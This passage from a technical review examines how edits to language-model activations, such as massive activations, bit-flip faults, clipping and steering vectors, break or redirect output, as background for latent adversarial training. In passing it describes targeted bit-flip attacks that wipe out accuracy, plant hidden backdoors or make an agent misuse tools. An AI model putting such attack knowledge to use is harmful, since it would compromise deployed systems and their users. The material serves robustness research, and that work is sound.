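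This does little against an adversary, because the extra normalisation applies to the blocks' own contributions and the adversary adds its edit directly to the residual stream. A large spike may even be harder for the blocks to cancel, since their contributions are more tightly bounded. If the ordinary entries in the deeper layers are smaller, an edit of a given size is larger relative to them.

Replacing normalisation with DynamicTanh would remove this mechanism. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained a model with DynamicTanh, and it predicted text about as well as their pre-norm model. The function passes each entry separately through an S-shaped curve with a bounded output, so an entry of 10⁹ would come out at the upper bound without affecting the outputs for the other 4,095 entries. That one value could still disrupt the next block. Jermyn's claim about a single activation therefore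 depends on the architecture, although it is plausible for the Llama-style models used in much LAT research.

### When the number format gives out

The calculation so far assumes exact arithmetic, but models often run in 16-bit formats. The largest finite number in float16 is 65,504, so an edit of 10⁹ turns the entry into infinity. Normalisation then divides the other entries by infinity, which gives zero, and divides infinity by itself, which gives NaN, short for "not a number". Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the next matrix multiplication fills the whole position with NaNs. Attention passes them to every later token, because a single NaN score makes every softmax output NaN. The loss becomes NaN too, so LAT code has to check for this before updating the weights.

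This can happen without an adversary. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that the natural activations of Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the range of float16, which led to infinities and NaN gradients. (They give the limit as 65,536, the next power of two above the actual maximum of 65,504.) They used float32 for these models instead.

RMSNorm would fail at much smaller values if it did all its arithmetic in float16, because it squares the entries and the square of 256 is already too large for that format. The divisor would then be infinite and every normalised entry zero. But Owen and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B in float16 and it predicted text normally, even with natural activations as large as about 2,600, whose squares are close to 7 million. The software must have avoided squaring in float16, most likely by converting the vector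 to float32 for the normalisation, which is common practice. That makes moderate spikes safe, but it cannot repair an entry that has already become infinite in the residual stream.

Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has about the same range as float32 and can therefore hold 10⁹, but this range leaves fewer bits for precision. Near 10⁹, neighbouring numbers are about 4.2 million apart, so the stored value is 998,244,352. If a later block subtracts 3,000 from it, the result rounds back to the same value, and the spike passes through all the remaining layers unchanged.

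Rounding also makes the context disappear sooner than it would in exact arithmetic. In the toy vector, the spike outweighs the other entries in a typical matrix product by a factor of about M/64. Once M exceeds roughly 33,000, their contribution is smaller than the rounding error of a bfloat16 result and is usually lost.

The coarse steps can also cancel a small edit. Between 2,048 and 4,096, bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart. If an activation is around 2,600 and the software stores the sum in this format, adding Jermyn's +5 leaves it unchanged.

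## Evidence from naturally huge activations and from hardware faults

Several research groups have changed a few numbers inside language models and measured the effect, though not to test LAT. Some removed massive activations to find out what these activations do. Others imitated hardware faults by flipping single bits, which can turn an ordinary number into an enormous one.

### Where the natural spikes are

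Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. When Llama-2-7B reads a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer are massive. They occur in entries 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

Llama-2-13B has only two massive activations, both at the first token, and the larger has a magnitude of about 1,260. In Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations reach 7,100 and also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". The largest in Llama-2-70B exceed 15,000.

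These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. An activation of median size averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A value of 5 would be abnormal at the position of the largest activation, even though 2,557 looks more like a fault out of context.

Peak values also differ between models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured a maximum of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. (They recorded activations at particular words, so they may have missed spikes at the first token.)

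### Setting the spikes to zero

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its massive activations by overwriting them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run as usual. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5.47 corresponds to a loss of 1.70, and a model that assigned equal probability to 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000.

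| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama-2-13B | set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

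Guessing would give about 40% accuracy on these tasks, so the edited models had lost almost all their ability. The means work just as well as the real values, so the spikes carry no information about the text and the model uses them as constants.

This supports Jermyn's claim that changing very few activations can break a model, but it complicates his account of how. The edit set every changed activation to zero, an ordinary value, and was extreme only because zero was so far from those activations' usual values. A rule that flagged large activations would have missed the edit and flagged the intact model instead. A size limit therefore has to measure how far each activation is from its own normal value.

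Even distance in standard deviations is only a rough guide to harm. Setting the largest spike in Llama-2-7B to zero would move it about 18 standard deviations from its usual value. Adding Jermyn's 5 to an activation of median size would move that activation about 17 standard deviations, yet by the RMSNorm calculation it would shrink the rest of the vector by only about 7%. The harm also depends on what the model uses the activation for.

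As a control, the researchers set an equal number of median-sized activations to zero, and performance did not drop. So zeroing just any few activations doesn't cause the damage. But moving an activation from 0.2 to 0 is a tiny edit, so this control can't show whether the damage depends on the position of the edit or its size. A stricter control would subtract 2,557 from an ordinary activation.

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much wider set of models. They included the token that marks the beginning of a text, which Sun, Chen and colleagues had left out by default, so the figures for Llama-2-7B differ somewhat. The table shows some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

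| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

GPT-2 and Phi-2 also came through almost unharmed. Setting the activations to their means made practically no difference in any model.

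The figure for Gemma-7B corresponds to a loss of about 56 per token. Guessing uniformly among its roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so the damaged model must be putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

At the other end of the table, Gemma-3-12B depends little on its massive activations, even though they are too large for float16. Owen and colleagues found no feature that reliably distinguishes the models that collapse from the rest. Models whose massive activations rise abruptly in the first layers, stay flat and fall abruptly at the end tend to degrade more, but Gemma-7B is an exception.

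All these edits reduce the shared divisor in the normalisation, whereas an added spike increases it. Models that tolerate the removal of a spike could therefore still fail when an adversary adds one.

Removing a naturally huge activation can make a model's output independent of the prompt, the same effect that the calculation predicted for adding a spike. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing left to right. At every position in the text, one of its residual-stream entries is up to five times as large as the next largest. When that entry is removed, the model repeats the same tokens whatever the prompt. Removing the largest entry of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy only a little on a small set of maths problems.

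### A single weight behind the spike

A model's huge activations can depend on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one parameter to zero, which raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy to chance. In an example from Apple's *The “Super Weight”*, Llama-7B writes complete gibberish after one weight is removed.

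These weights are in the down projection, the matrix that holds the output directions of an MLP block's neurons, so each links one neuron to one entry of the residual stream. If the neuron is very active at the first token and the weight is large, their product is a massive activation. Deleting the weight has much the same effect as deleting that activation.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal using the positions Yu and colleagues published for five models. They also measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions where random guessing scores 25%.

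| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |

OLMo-7B still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly when its perplexity was 42,024. The test only measures whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct one of four given answers, and a model can partly keep this ability after it can no longer write coherently. A developer who checked for damage only with multiple-choice questions could underestimate it.

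Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest weights of the down projections to zero in five other models, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.20, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, at 0.83, so size alone does not identify a critical weight. They also conclude that super weights are not universal. This conclusion goes beyond what they tested, because Yu and colleagues had found the critical positions by looking for activation spikes, and nobody searched these five models that way.

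### Whether a model can do without spikes

If developers could build models without massive activations, a single size limit could cover more of the network. Some changes to the architecture shrink these activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues added an extra learned key and value to attention to serve as a constant, and GPT-2 models trained this way developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that this change does not work for every model.

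Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a more radical design that splits the residual stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream. The model computes its output from a second, protected stream, which only accumulates results. If spikes arise because a single stream has to hold both temporary work and results, they should not appear in the protected stream.

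The protected stream still developed a spike. In models with 290 million parameters, Vemula averaged each entry's magnitude across tokens and divided the largest average by the median. This ratio was 28.3 in a standard transformer and 7.0 in the protected stream. But the spike in the protected stream was 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average, while the standard model's largest entry showed no such increase. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised the first-token figure from 3.36 to 4.69. Vemula concludes that the spikes probably do something the model needs.

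However, a comparison in the same study suggests that a model can manage without a spike at the first token if its attention works differently. Normalising the queries and keys inside attention reduced the ratio to 6.8 and left the dominant entry much smaller at the first token than elsewhere, yet this model predicted text about as well as the others. All of this evidence comes from very small models whose ratios are far below 1,000. In any case, a developer who applies LAT to an existing model has to work with the spikes that model already has.

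### How one flipped bit makes an enormous number

Radiation, ageing chips or too low a voltage can change a bit in a computer from 0 to 1 or back. What this does to a number depends on which bit it is. A float16 number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and unless it is extremely small its value is

(−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + f/1024)

where s is the sign bit, e is the whole number in the exponent bits (0 to 30 for finite values) and f is the one in the fraction bits. Engineers count the bits from 0, so the highest exponent bit is bit 14. It contributes 16 to e. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and an activation of 0.2 becomes about 13,100. A value of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and anything between 1 and 2 becomes NaN.

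Bit 14 is 0 in every number with a magnitude below 2 and 1 in every finite number with a magnitude of 2 or more. Most activations are below 2, so flipping bit 14 is the only single flip that can raise them above it. In a number that is already large, the same flip divides by 65,536 instead, so it can remove a spike as well as create one. A massive activation of 2,622, for example, drops to 0.04.

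In bfloat16, the highest exponent bit contributes 128 to the exponent, so a fault that flips this bit turns 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷, which is more than 10²⁸ times Jermyn's 10⁹.

### Random faults in activations

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a tool called LLMFI that flips one bit while a language model runs. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 tasks in float16, with ten random faults per question. Each fault hit either an activation, to mimic a computation error, or a weight, to mimic a memory error. The tool also treats prompt processing separately from the step that computes the first token of the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

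| Task | No fault | Activation, during prompt | Activation, at first answer token | Weight, during prompt | Weight, at first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 82.05 | 83.12 |
| ARC (science questions) | 76.31 | 75.73 | 73.41 | 74.93 | 75.82 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 61.22 | 60.39 | 59.97 | 59.29 | 59.02 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 38.23 | 37.43 |

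Most random faults clearly do no harm. Huang and colleagues report accuracy, not the share of faults that do harm, but the worst loss on BoolQ was 4.24 points, or about one correct answer in twenty.

On the multiple-choice tasks, an activation fault does several times more damage at the first answer token than during the prompt. This fits the calculation that a single spike does the most harm at the last token of the prompt.

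Nearly all the harm seems to come from flips of bit 14. Flipping it in Phi's activations during the prompt lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in sixteen, so this loss of 21.2 points should lower the average over all bits by about 1.3 points. Phi's average under random flips was 1.29 points lower. The match may be partly luck, since accuracy with flips at the other bits ranged from 80.46% to 92.89%, with the highest score above the fault-free one. Still, it suggests that the harmful activation faults are mostly those that change a value enormously.

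The damage also depends on where the fault occurs. In the last block, faults in the down projection did the most damage, with BoolQ accuracies between 72% and 77%. Accuracy was fairly steady for faults in all but the last three or four blocks, where it fell slightly. On ARC, Phi scored 81.3% to 82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% with faults in the last three. Huang and colleagues think that later blocks partly correct an error, and that too few blocks remain to correct one near the end.

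Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that the earlier layers were slightly more vulnerable. They simulated a different kind of hardware, on which OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B multiply 8-bit integers and accumulate the results as 32-bit integers. They also injected faults into these results at a chosen rate instead of once per run. This may explain why the two studies disagree, and the differences between layers are small in both.

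Xie and colleagues mostly flipped bit 30, which changes the raw integer by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, before the software rescales it. This happens to be close to Jermyn's 10⁹. The damage depended on what came next in the network. Faults were by far the worst in the attention output and the down projection, which both feed the residual stream that the model then normalises. Xie and colleagues showed experimentally that a single large error before normalisation changes the whole vector after it, which directly supports the mechanism behind Jermyn's claim.

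They also compared a few large errors in OPT-1.3B with many small ones that add up to the same total. In the parts that feed a normalisation, the model tolerated only the many small errors. In parts such as the keys, it tolerated both, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious harm. A limit on the largest entry alone would not rule out those medium-sized errors.

The result for keys may not carry over to float16 or bfloat16, because the hardware in this study converts keys back to 8-bit integers, which caps the size of any error. That cap would not limit an adversary that edits keys in floating point.

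### Faults in weights, random and chosen

A fault in an activation lasts for one step of the computation, but a corrupted weight affects every token until somebody reloads the model. Accordingly, in the LLMFI results, weight faults during the prompt lowered performance more than activation faults did on all four tasks in the table. A LAT adversary doesn't change the weights, but if it edits every token position, its effect is similarly broad.

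Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, measured how often random weight faults are catastrophic. They stored the weights of OPT-125M as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with probability 0.0003. The model has about 85 million of these weights, so each trial corrupted roughly 200,000 bits. In 474 of 500 trials, perplexity stayed at or below 100, and in most of those it was close to normal. In the other 26 trials (5.2%), it rose above 100, reaching as high as 6,442.

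The researchers traced representative failures to single bits. Flipping a bit in an 8-bit integer weight cannot make the weight enormous, because the format has no exponent. But the critical weights all multiplied the same activation channel, number 706, whose values reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error ΔW in a weight that multiplies an activation x produces an output error of x · ΔW, so the same flip causes about 30 times as much output error when channel 706 is at 6 as it would on a neighbour at 0.2.

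Their defence spreads the large channel out. It multiplies the activations X by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by the transpose of Q, which leaves the product unchanged:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Ideally, rotation spreads a value of 6 in one of 768 channels across all of them, at about 0.22 each, so no weight multiplies an unusually large value. The rotated models had no catastrophic failures in tests of 1,000 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

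Random faults are weak evidence of what an adversary can do, because an adversary chooses what to change. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 67.3% to 0% by flipping three bits. OPT-125M usually survived 200,000 random bit flips. The models and measures differ, but the gap is so large that the choice of bits almost certainly matters more than their number. LAT adversaries typically use gradients to choose their edits, as many bit-flip attacks do, so they are likely to find the few sensitive places that random faults nearly always miss.

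If an attacker chooses the right place, a tiny fault can also produce specific, coherent misbehaviour instead of garbage. Liu and Chen cite one attack that plants a hidden backdoor in a neural network by flipping a single bit, and another that makes an AI agent misuse its tools. A targeted adversary in LAT is meant to cause this kind of misbehaviour by changing activations.

### Clipping values to their normal range

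One defence against enormous values is to keep each layer's activations within their normal range. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes an earlier system, Ranger, that does this, using normal data to establish the range. If a layer normally stays below 10, a value of 13,100 would come out as 10 at most. Much of the research on hardware faults of this kind concerns image classifiers.

Huang and colleagues tested a related idea on Phi by running the down projection in 8-bit integers, which limit how large a corrupted value can become. With random activation faults at the first answer token, this raised accuracy on BoolQ from 79.35% to 81.74%, compared with 84.00% without faults, so it recovered about half of the loss. On ARC, it recovered a little over a third. When no fault occurred, the change lowered accuracy by about one point.

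Massive activations make clipping harder because a single range for a whole layer has to include them, which makes it far too wide for nearly all the layer's other entries. Suppose a fault in Llama-2-7B raises an ordinary entry from 0.2 to 13,100, and the software clips it to about 2,600, the largest value the layer normally contains. Normalisation would still shrink the other entries at that token by a factor of about 200, compared with about 1,000 without clipping.

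Separate ranges for each entry would help, except in entries 1415 and 2533, where a value near 2,600 or −1,500 is normal at the first token but wrong at most others. For these two entries, the range would have to depend on the token too. Otherwise the check would also miss a fault that turns the spike of 2,622 into 0.04, because 0.04 is normal for that entry at almost every other token.

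## Evidence from steering: how output changes as an edit grows

In activation steering, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, for instance to make its replies more cheerful. Unlike in LAT, they usually fix the direction beforehand, and they don't train the model to resist the edit. Many repeat the experiment with increasingly strong edits, which gives the closest thing to a dose-response curve for deliberate edits.

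### Adding a vector and scoring the result

The basic operation is

h ← h + αv

where h is a token's residual-stream vector at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to run the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built vectors in this way from 500 texts of each kind. They did so for twelve concepts, such as "joy", "evil" and "medical", in eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters.

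A sweep needs one score for the behaviour and another for the quality of the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues scored behaviour by sampling 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and asking another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Any related word counted, even in a sentence that made no sense, so the word "joyful" repeated fifty times would score the same as a joyful paragraph. They scored quality by measuring how much the average loss rose on a million tokens of web text.

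Other studies filter out broken replies. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards a reply if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token occurs more than 15 times in a row, or if its perplexity under the unsteered model exceeds e⁵, or about 148. The repetition rule is useful because a perplexity limit can miss repetitive text. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strongly steered Gemma-3 models wrote things like "contentment contentment", which had low perplexity under another language model because it was very easy to predict.

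Coefficients from different studies are not comparable, because the effect also depends on the lengths of v and h, the layer and the number of tokens edited. The emotion study compares strengths of 0.005 and 0.05. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which scales below 50 left a model's capabilities intact. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use coefficients up to 200, and up to 2,000 when they first shorten v to length 1.

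### From no effect to repetition

Taimeskhanov and colleagues usually steered a middle layer. In most of their sweeps, the presence of the concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α grows, barely changing at first, then rising steeply and levelling off. The loss is lowest without steering, rises on both sides of zero and flattens out at large strengths. In a simplified model, they prove that the added loss grows with α² when α is small, so doubling a weak edit quadruples the added loss. Any steering therefore raises the loss, but a weak enough edit raises it very little.

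Between these extremes, most words related to the concept first become more likely, then less likely as a few tokens take up most of the probability. In the simplified model, words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. This leaves a range of strengths where the model favours the concept but still spreads its probability over enough words to write normally. The location of that range varies from prompt to prompt. Braun (2025) also points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs.

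The edit size at which a concept seems to appear also depends on how the output is scored. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the concept seemed to appear at small edit sizes, but the judge was counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of this early rise.

An edit can reduce a model's accuracy at arithmetic even when it is too weak to disrupt fluent prose. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) measures its edits as a percentage of the average length of the residual-stream vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest edit that kept accuracy on multiplication problems within 5 points of its baseline was 1%. The paper calls its own edits of up to about 13% moderate, and it cites earlier work that reported good results with a vector nearly ten times as long as the residual-stream vector.

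The number of tokens edited may explain some of this large gap. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) varied the share of token positions it steered in Gemma 2-2B. Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share, and the best steering strength tended to be higher when fewer positions were steered.

Models also differ in whether and how they break. In the emotion study, a tenfold increase in steering strength left Gemma-2-2B coherent, with slightly lower perplexity than before. The Gemma-3 models began to repeat themselves. Qwen2.5 began to produce Chinese tokens, with perplexities above 2,400, and Llama-3.2's perplexity reached 1,870.

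### Collapse in languages with shorter activations

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such collapses. They steered Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B towards positive or negative sentiment in eleven languages. They built one set of vectors from English word lists and another from lists in all eleven languages, and tried coefficients of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment, and a separate program checked whether each reply was still in the prompt's language.

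As the coefficient approached 1.0, the English vectors often caused "linguistic collapse", in which the text was too incoherent to have a sentiment, especially in Qwen and Llama. The multilingual vectors were generally more stable, though Gemma was prone to collapse at 1.0.

Laurent and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in length. Gemma's activations reach lengths above 10,000, but those for Javanese text are only about 2,000 long. The multilingual vector is about 5,000 long, 2.5 times as long as the Javanese activations, and the researchers think it pushes them far outside their normal range. They suspect that the English vectors do more damage because they are longer, and that averaging over languages makes the multilingual vector shorter.

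This is plausible but unproven, because the study did not vary length while holding everything else constant. Models are also worse at Javanese than at English, which could make their Javanese easier to disrupt. The researchers edited every layer in this sweep, and the edits add up in the residual stream, so the total change may have been much larger than any single vector.

They changed only selected entries of each vector, because in early tests on Qwen and Llama, editing all of them often produced gibberish. This fits Jermyn's rule that the Surgeon should change only a small share of a layer. But leaving out entries also makes the edit vector shorter, so its length may have mattered rather than the number of entries changed.

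### Where the curve ends

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove what happens as the coefficient grows without limit. If the edit covers every token position of a pre-norm transformer, the logits approach

Norm(±v) · Wᵀ

where W is the output matrix and the sign is that of α. The prompt has dropped out of the formula, as it did in the calculation for a single entry of 10⁹. The flat ends of the measured loss curves agree with this.

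At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens in models steered towards "evil" included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly". A very strong edit along a meaningful direction therefore makes the model more likely to produce words that match the direction's meaning, not random tokens.

Jermyn barred edits to the last few layers so that the Surgeon couldn't directly choose the model's words, but a large enough edit to a middle layer can also force particular words. The ban therefore only works if the size of edits is limited too.

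These sweeps show that large edits break text, but they don't establish that one extreme entry can, because steering vectors usually spread over many activations. The proof covers a vector with a single nonzero entry, provided the adversary adds it at every position, but the experiments used ordinary steering vectors.

The study of chaos steers Qwen2.5-0.5B along the output direction of a single MLP neuron, which is a little closer to Jermyn's "this neuron gets +5". That direction has length 0.606, so the neuron's value has to change by 312 to match an ordinary steering vector of length 189. An increase of 5 would add a vector of length about 3, and that length can also be spread over many entries.

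### Splitting an edit into a turn and a change of length

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both the activation's direction and its length, and a single coefficient controls both changes. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates them. Let r be the length of the activation, s a steering direction of length 1, and c the cosine of the angle between them. The activation then has a component rc along s and a component of length r√(1 − c²) perpendicular to s.

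Adding αs changes the part along s to rc + α and leaves the other part alone. If the cosine after the edit is to be γ, the ratio of the two parts must be γ/√(1 − γ²). Solving for the coefficient gives

α = r · ( γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

The coefficient can become very large because √(1 − γ²) approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Adding a multiple of s doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to s, so a high cosine requires making the part along s much larger. If the activation starts at right angles to s, reaching a cosine of 0.7 requires an edit about as long as the activation. A cosine of 0.99 requires an edit about 7 times as long as the activation, and 0.999 requires one about 22 times as long.

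The coefficient is also proportional to the activation's length, r. At the lengths Laurent and colleagues report, turning an activation from a right angle with the steering vector to a cosine of 0.7 takes a coefficient of about 25 in Llama-3.2-3B, where activations are about 25 long. A Gemma activation of length 10,000 needs a coefficient of about 9,800. Jermyn's edit, which adds 5 to one entry, would turn the Llama activation by roughly 11 degrees and the Gemma activation by 0.03 degrees.

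The length of activation vectors also varies within a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of the length is 7% of the mean at the last prompt token, but 479% across all prompt tokens. Much of this variation comes from the first token, whose vector is very long. A steering coefficient that strongly changes the direction of most tokens' vectors may barely change the direction of that one.

### What happens when the length stays fixed

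Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering every token at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. The steering vectors represented truthfulness, positive sentiment or low toxicity. One method rotated each activation to a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector and kept its length. Another rotated it the same way and multiplied its length by 1.2. The task score measures the intended behaviour, such as the share of positive replies.

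| Target cosine | Turn from a right angle | Change in task score, length fixed | Perplexity, length fixed | Perplexity, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | +1.59 points | × 1.10 | × 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | +6.03 points | × 1.71 | × 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | +6.72 points | × 7.98 | × 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44° | +3.45 points | × 151.8 | × 83.5 |

The turns are calculated for an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction, while the other figures are averages over models and datasets. Most of the benefit comes by the time the cosine reaches 0.3. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds less than a point to the task score but more than quadruples perplexity, and at 0.7 the task score falls too. At that strength, Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity rose by a factor of 453, more than the average.

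Researchers had hoped that keeping an activation's length fixed would protect the text, since its direction seems to carry the concepts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simple classifier identified the sentiment of a text with 92.5% accuracy from the full activation, 92.4% from its direction alone, and 53.4%, close to guessing, from its length alone.

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the vector by 20% nearly halved perplexity, and shortening it by 10% raised the perplexity factor from 151.8 to 262.5. Task scores differed by at most 2.5 points across the lengths tested. Plain addition, with a coefficient calculated for each token to reach the same cosine, also lengthens the vector, and it usually did less damage than rotating the vector at fixed length.

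Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for information other than the concept. Another possible explanation is normalisation, which gives the next block practically the same input whatever the vector's length. The block's output is then added to the residual stream, where it changes the direction of a longer vector less. Under strong steering, the later blocks may be responding to an abnormal input, and a longer vector would weaken the effect of their response. The study did not test either explanation.

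Keeping an activation's length fixed also only weakly limits the size of an edit. If the activation starts at a right angle to some direction, rotating it until its cosine with that direction is 0.7 moves it by 76% of its length. An adversary that could reverse the activation would move it by 200% of its length.

### Reducing collateral damage

Two edits can turn an activation equally far towards a concept but raise perplexity by different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva held the activation's length and its cosine with the concept fixed, and rotated the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15 to 21% when they rotated it in random directions, and by 32 to 43% when they rotated it in directions along which activations normally vary a lot.

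Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to find the least harmful of these edits. They define collateral damage as the unintended change along directions other than the target. To estimate it for an edit that changes h to x, they compute

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where the matrix Σ records how large activations usually are in each direction on ordinary text. If their mean square is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, an equally long edit costs 100 times as much along the former. Their method, COAST, keeps the length and the target cosine fixed and searches for the x with the lowest cost.

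In Gemma-2-9B-IT, plain addition reached a steering success rate of 30 to 40% only when performance on other tasks fell by 10 to 20%. An earlier method that rotates activations within a fixed plane preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST improved the success rate by up to 30% over this rotation. They also report that it improved accuracy by up to 20% over plain addition at the same success rate.

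They also found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as their damage score rose in Qwen2.5-14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9. This is weaker support than the correlations suggest, because stronger steering would presumably lower accuracy and raise almost any measure of damage. The comparison at equal success is better evidence that the choice of direction matters.

Some of the damage comes from applying steering to prompts that don't need it. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found that several strong methods made models more truthful on one test but considerably worse at general knowledge and maths questions. Their method restores the activation's original length after each edit, and weakens or skips the edit when the prompt's activation is unlike the examples used to design the steering. It largely preserved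 performance on unrelated tasks.

In LAT, only a targeted adversary has a reason to avoid collateral damage, so targeted and untargeted adversaries can make very different edits under the same size limit.

### Plateaus around normal activations

A small edit may have little effect because the model corrects it. Stefan Heimersheim set out this idea in a 2024 interim report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He expected real activations to sit on plateaus, where the output hardly changes until an edit reaches a certain size. A smooth curve such as α² is also flat near zero, but a plateau stays flat for longer and ends more abruptly.

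*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) tested this by gradually moving the residual-stream vector after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output usually stayed nearly the same at first, changed sharply at a boundary, then stabilized again. Dissimilar prompts lay in different regions. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes these experiments, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as preliminary.

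The protection may not extend to synthetic activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built activations from components that a separate network had learned from real ones. It then moved both kinds towards random activations and recorded how soon a late layer changed by a set amount. The synthetic activations lacked the plateaus found around the real ones. If this holds for LAT, slightly enlarging an edit that has already left the normal range may do much more damage.

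The width of a plateau also depends on the direction of the edit. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures this width by turning an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recording the smallest angle at which the response in later layers exceeds a threshold. This angle is smaller for some directions than for others. Plateaus are also more pronounced when more layers lie between the edit and the measurement, so an edit in an early layer may need to be larger than one in a later layer to have the same effect.

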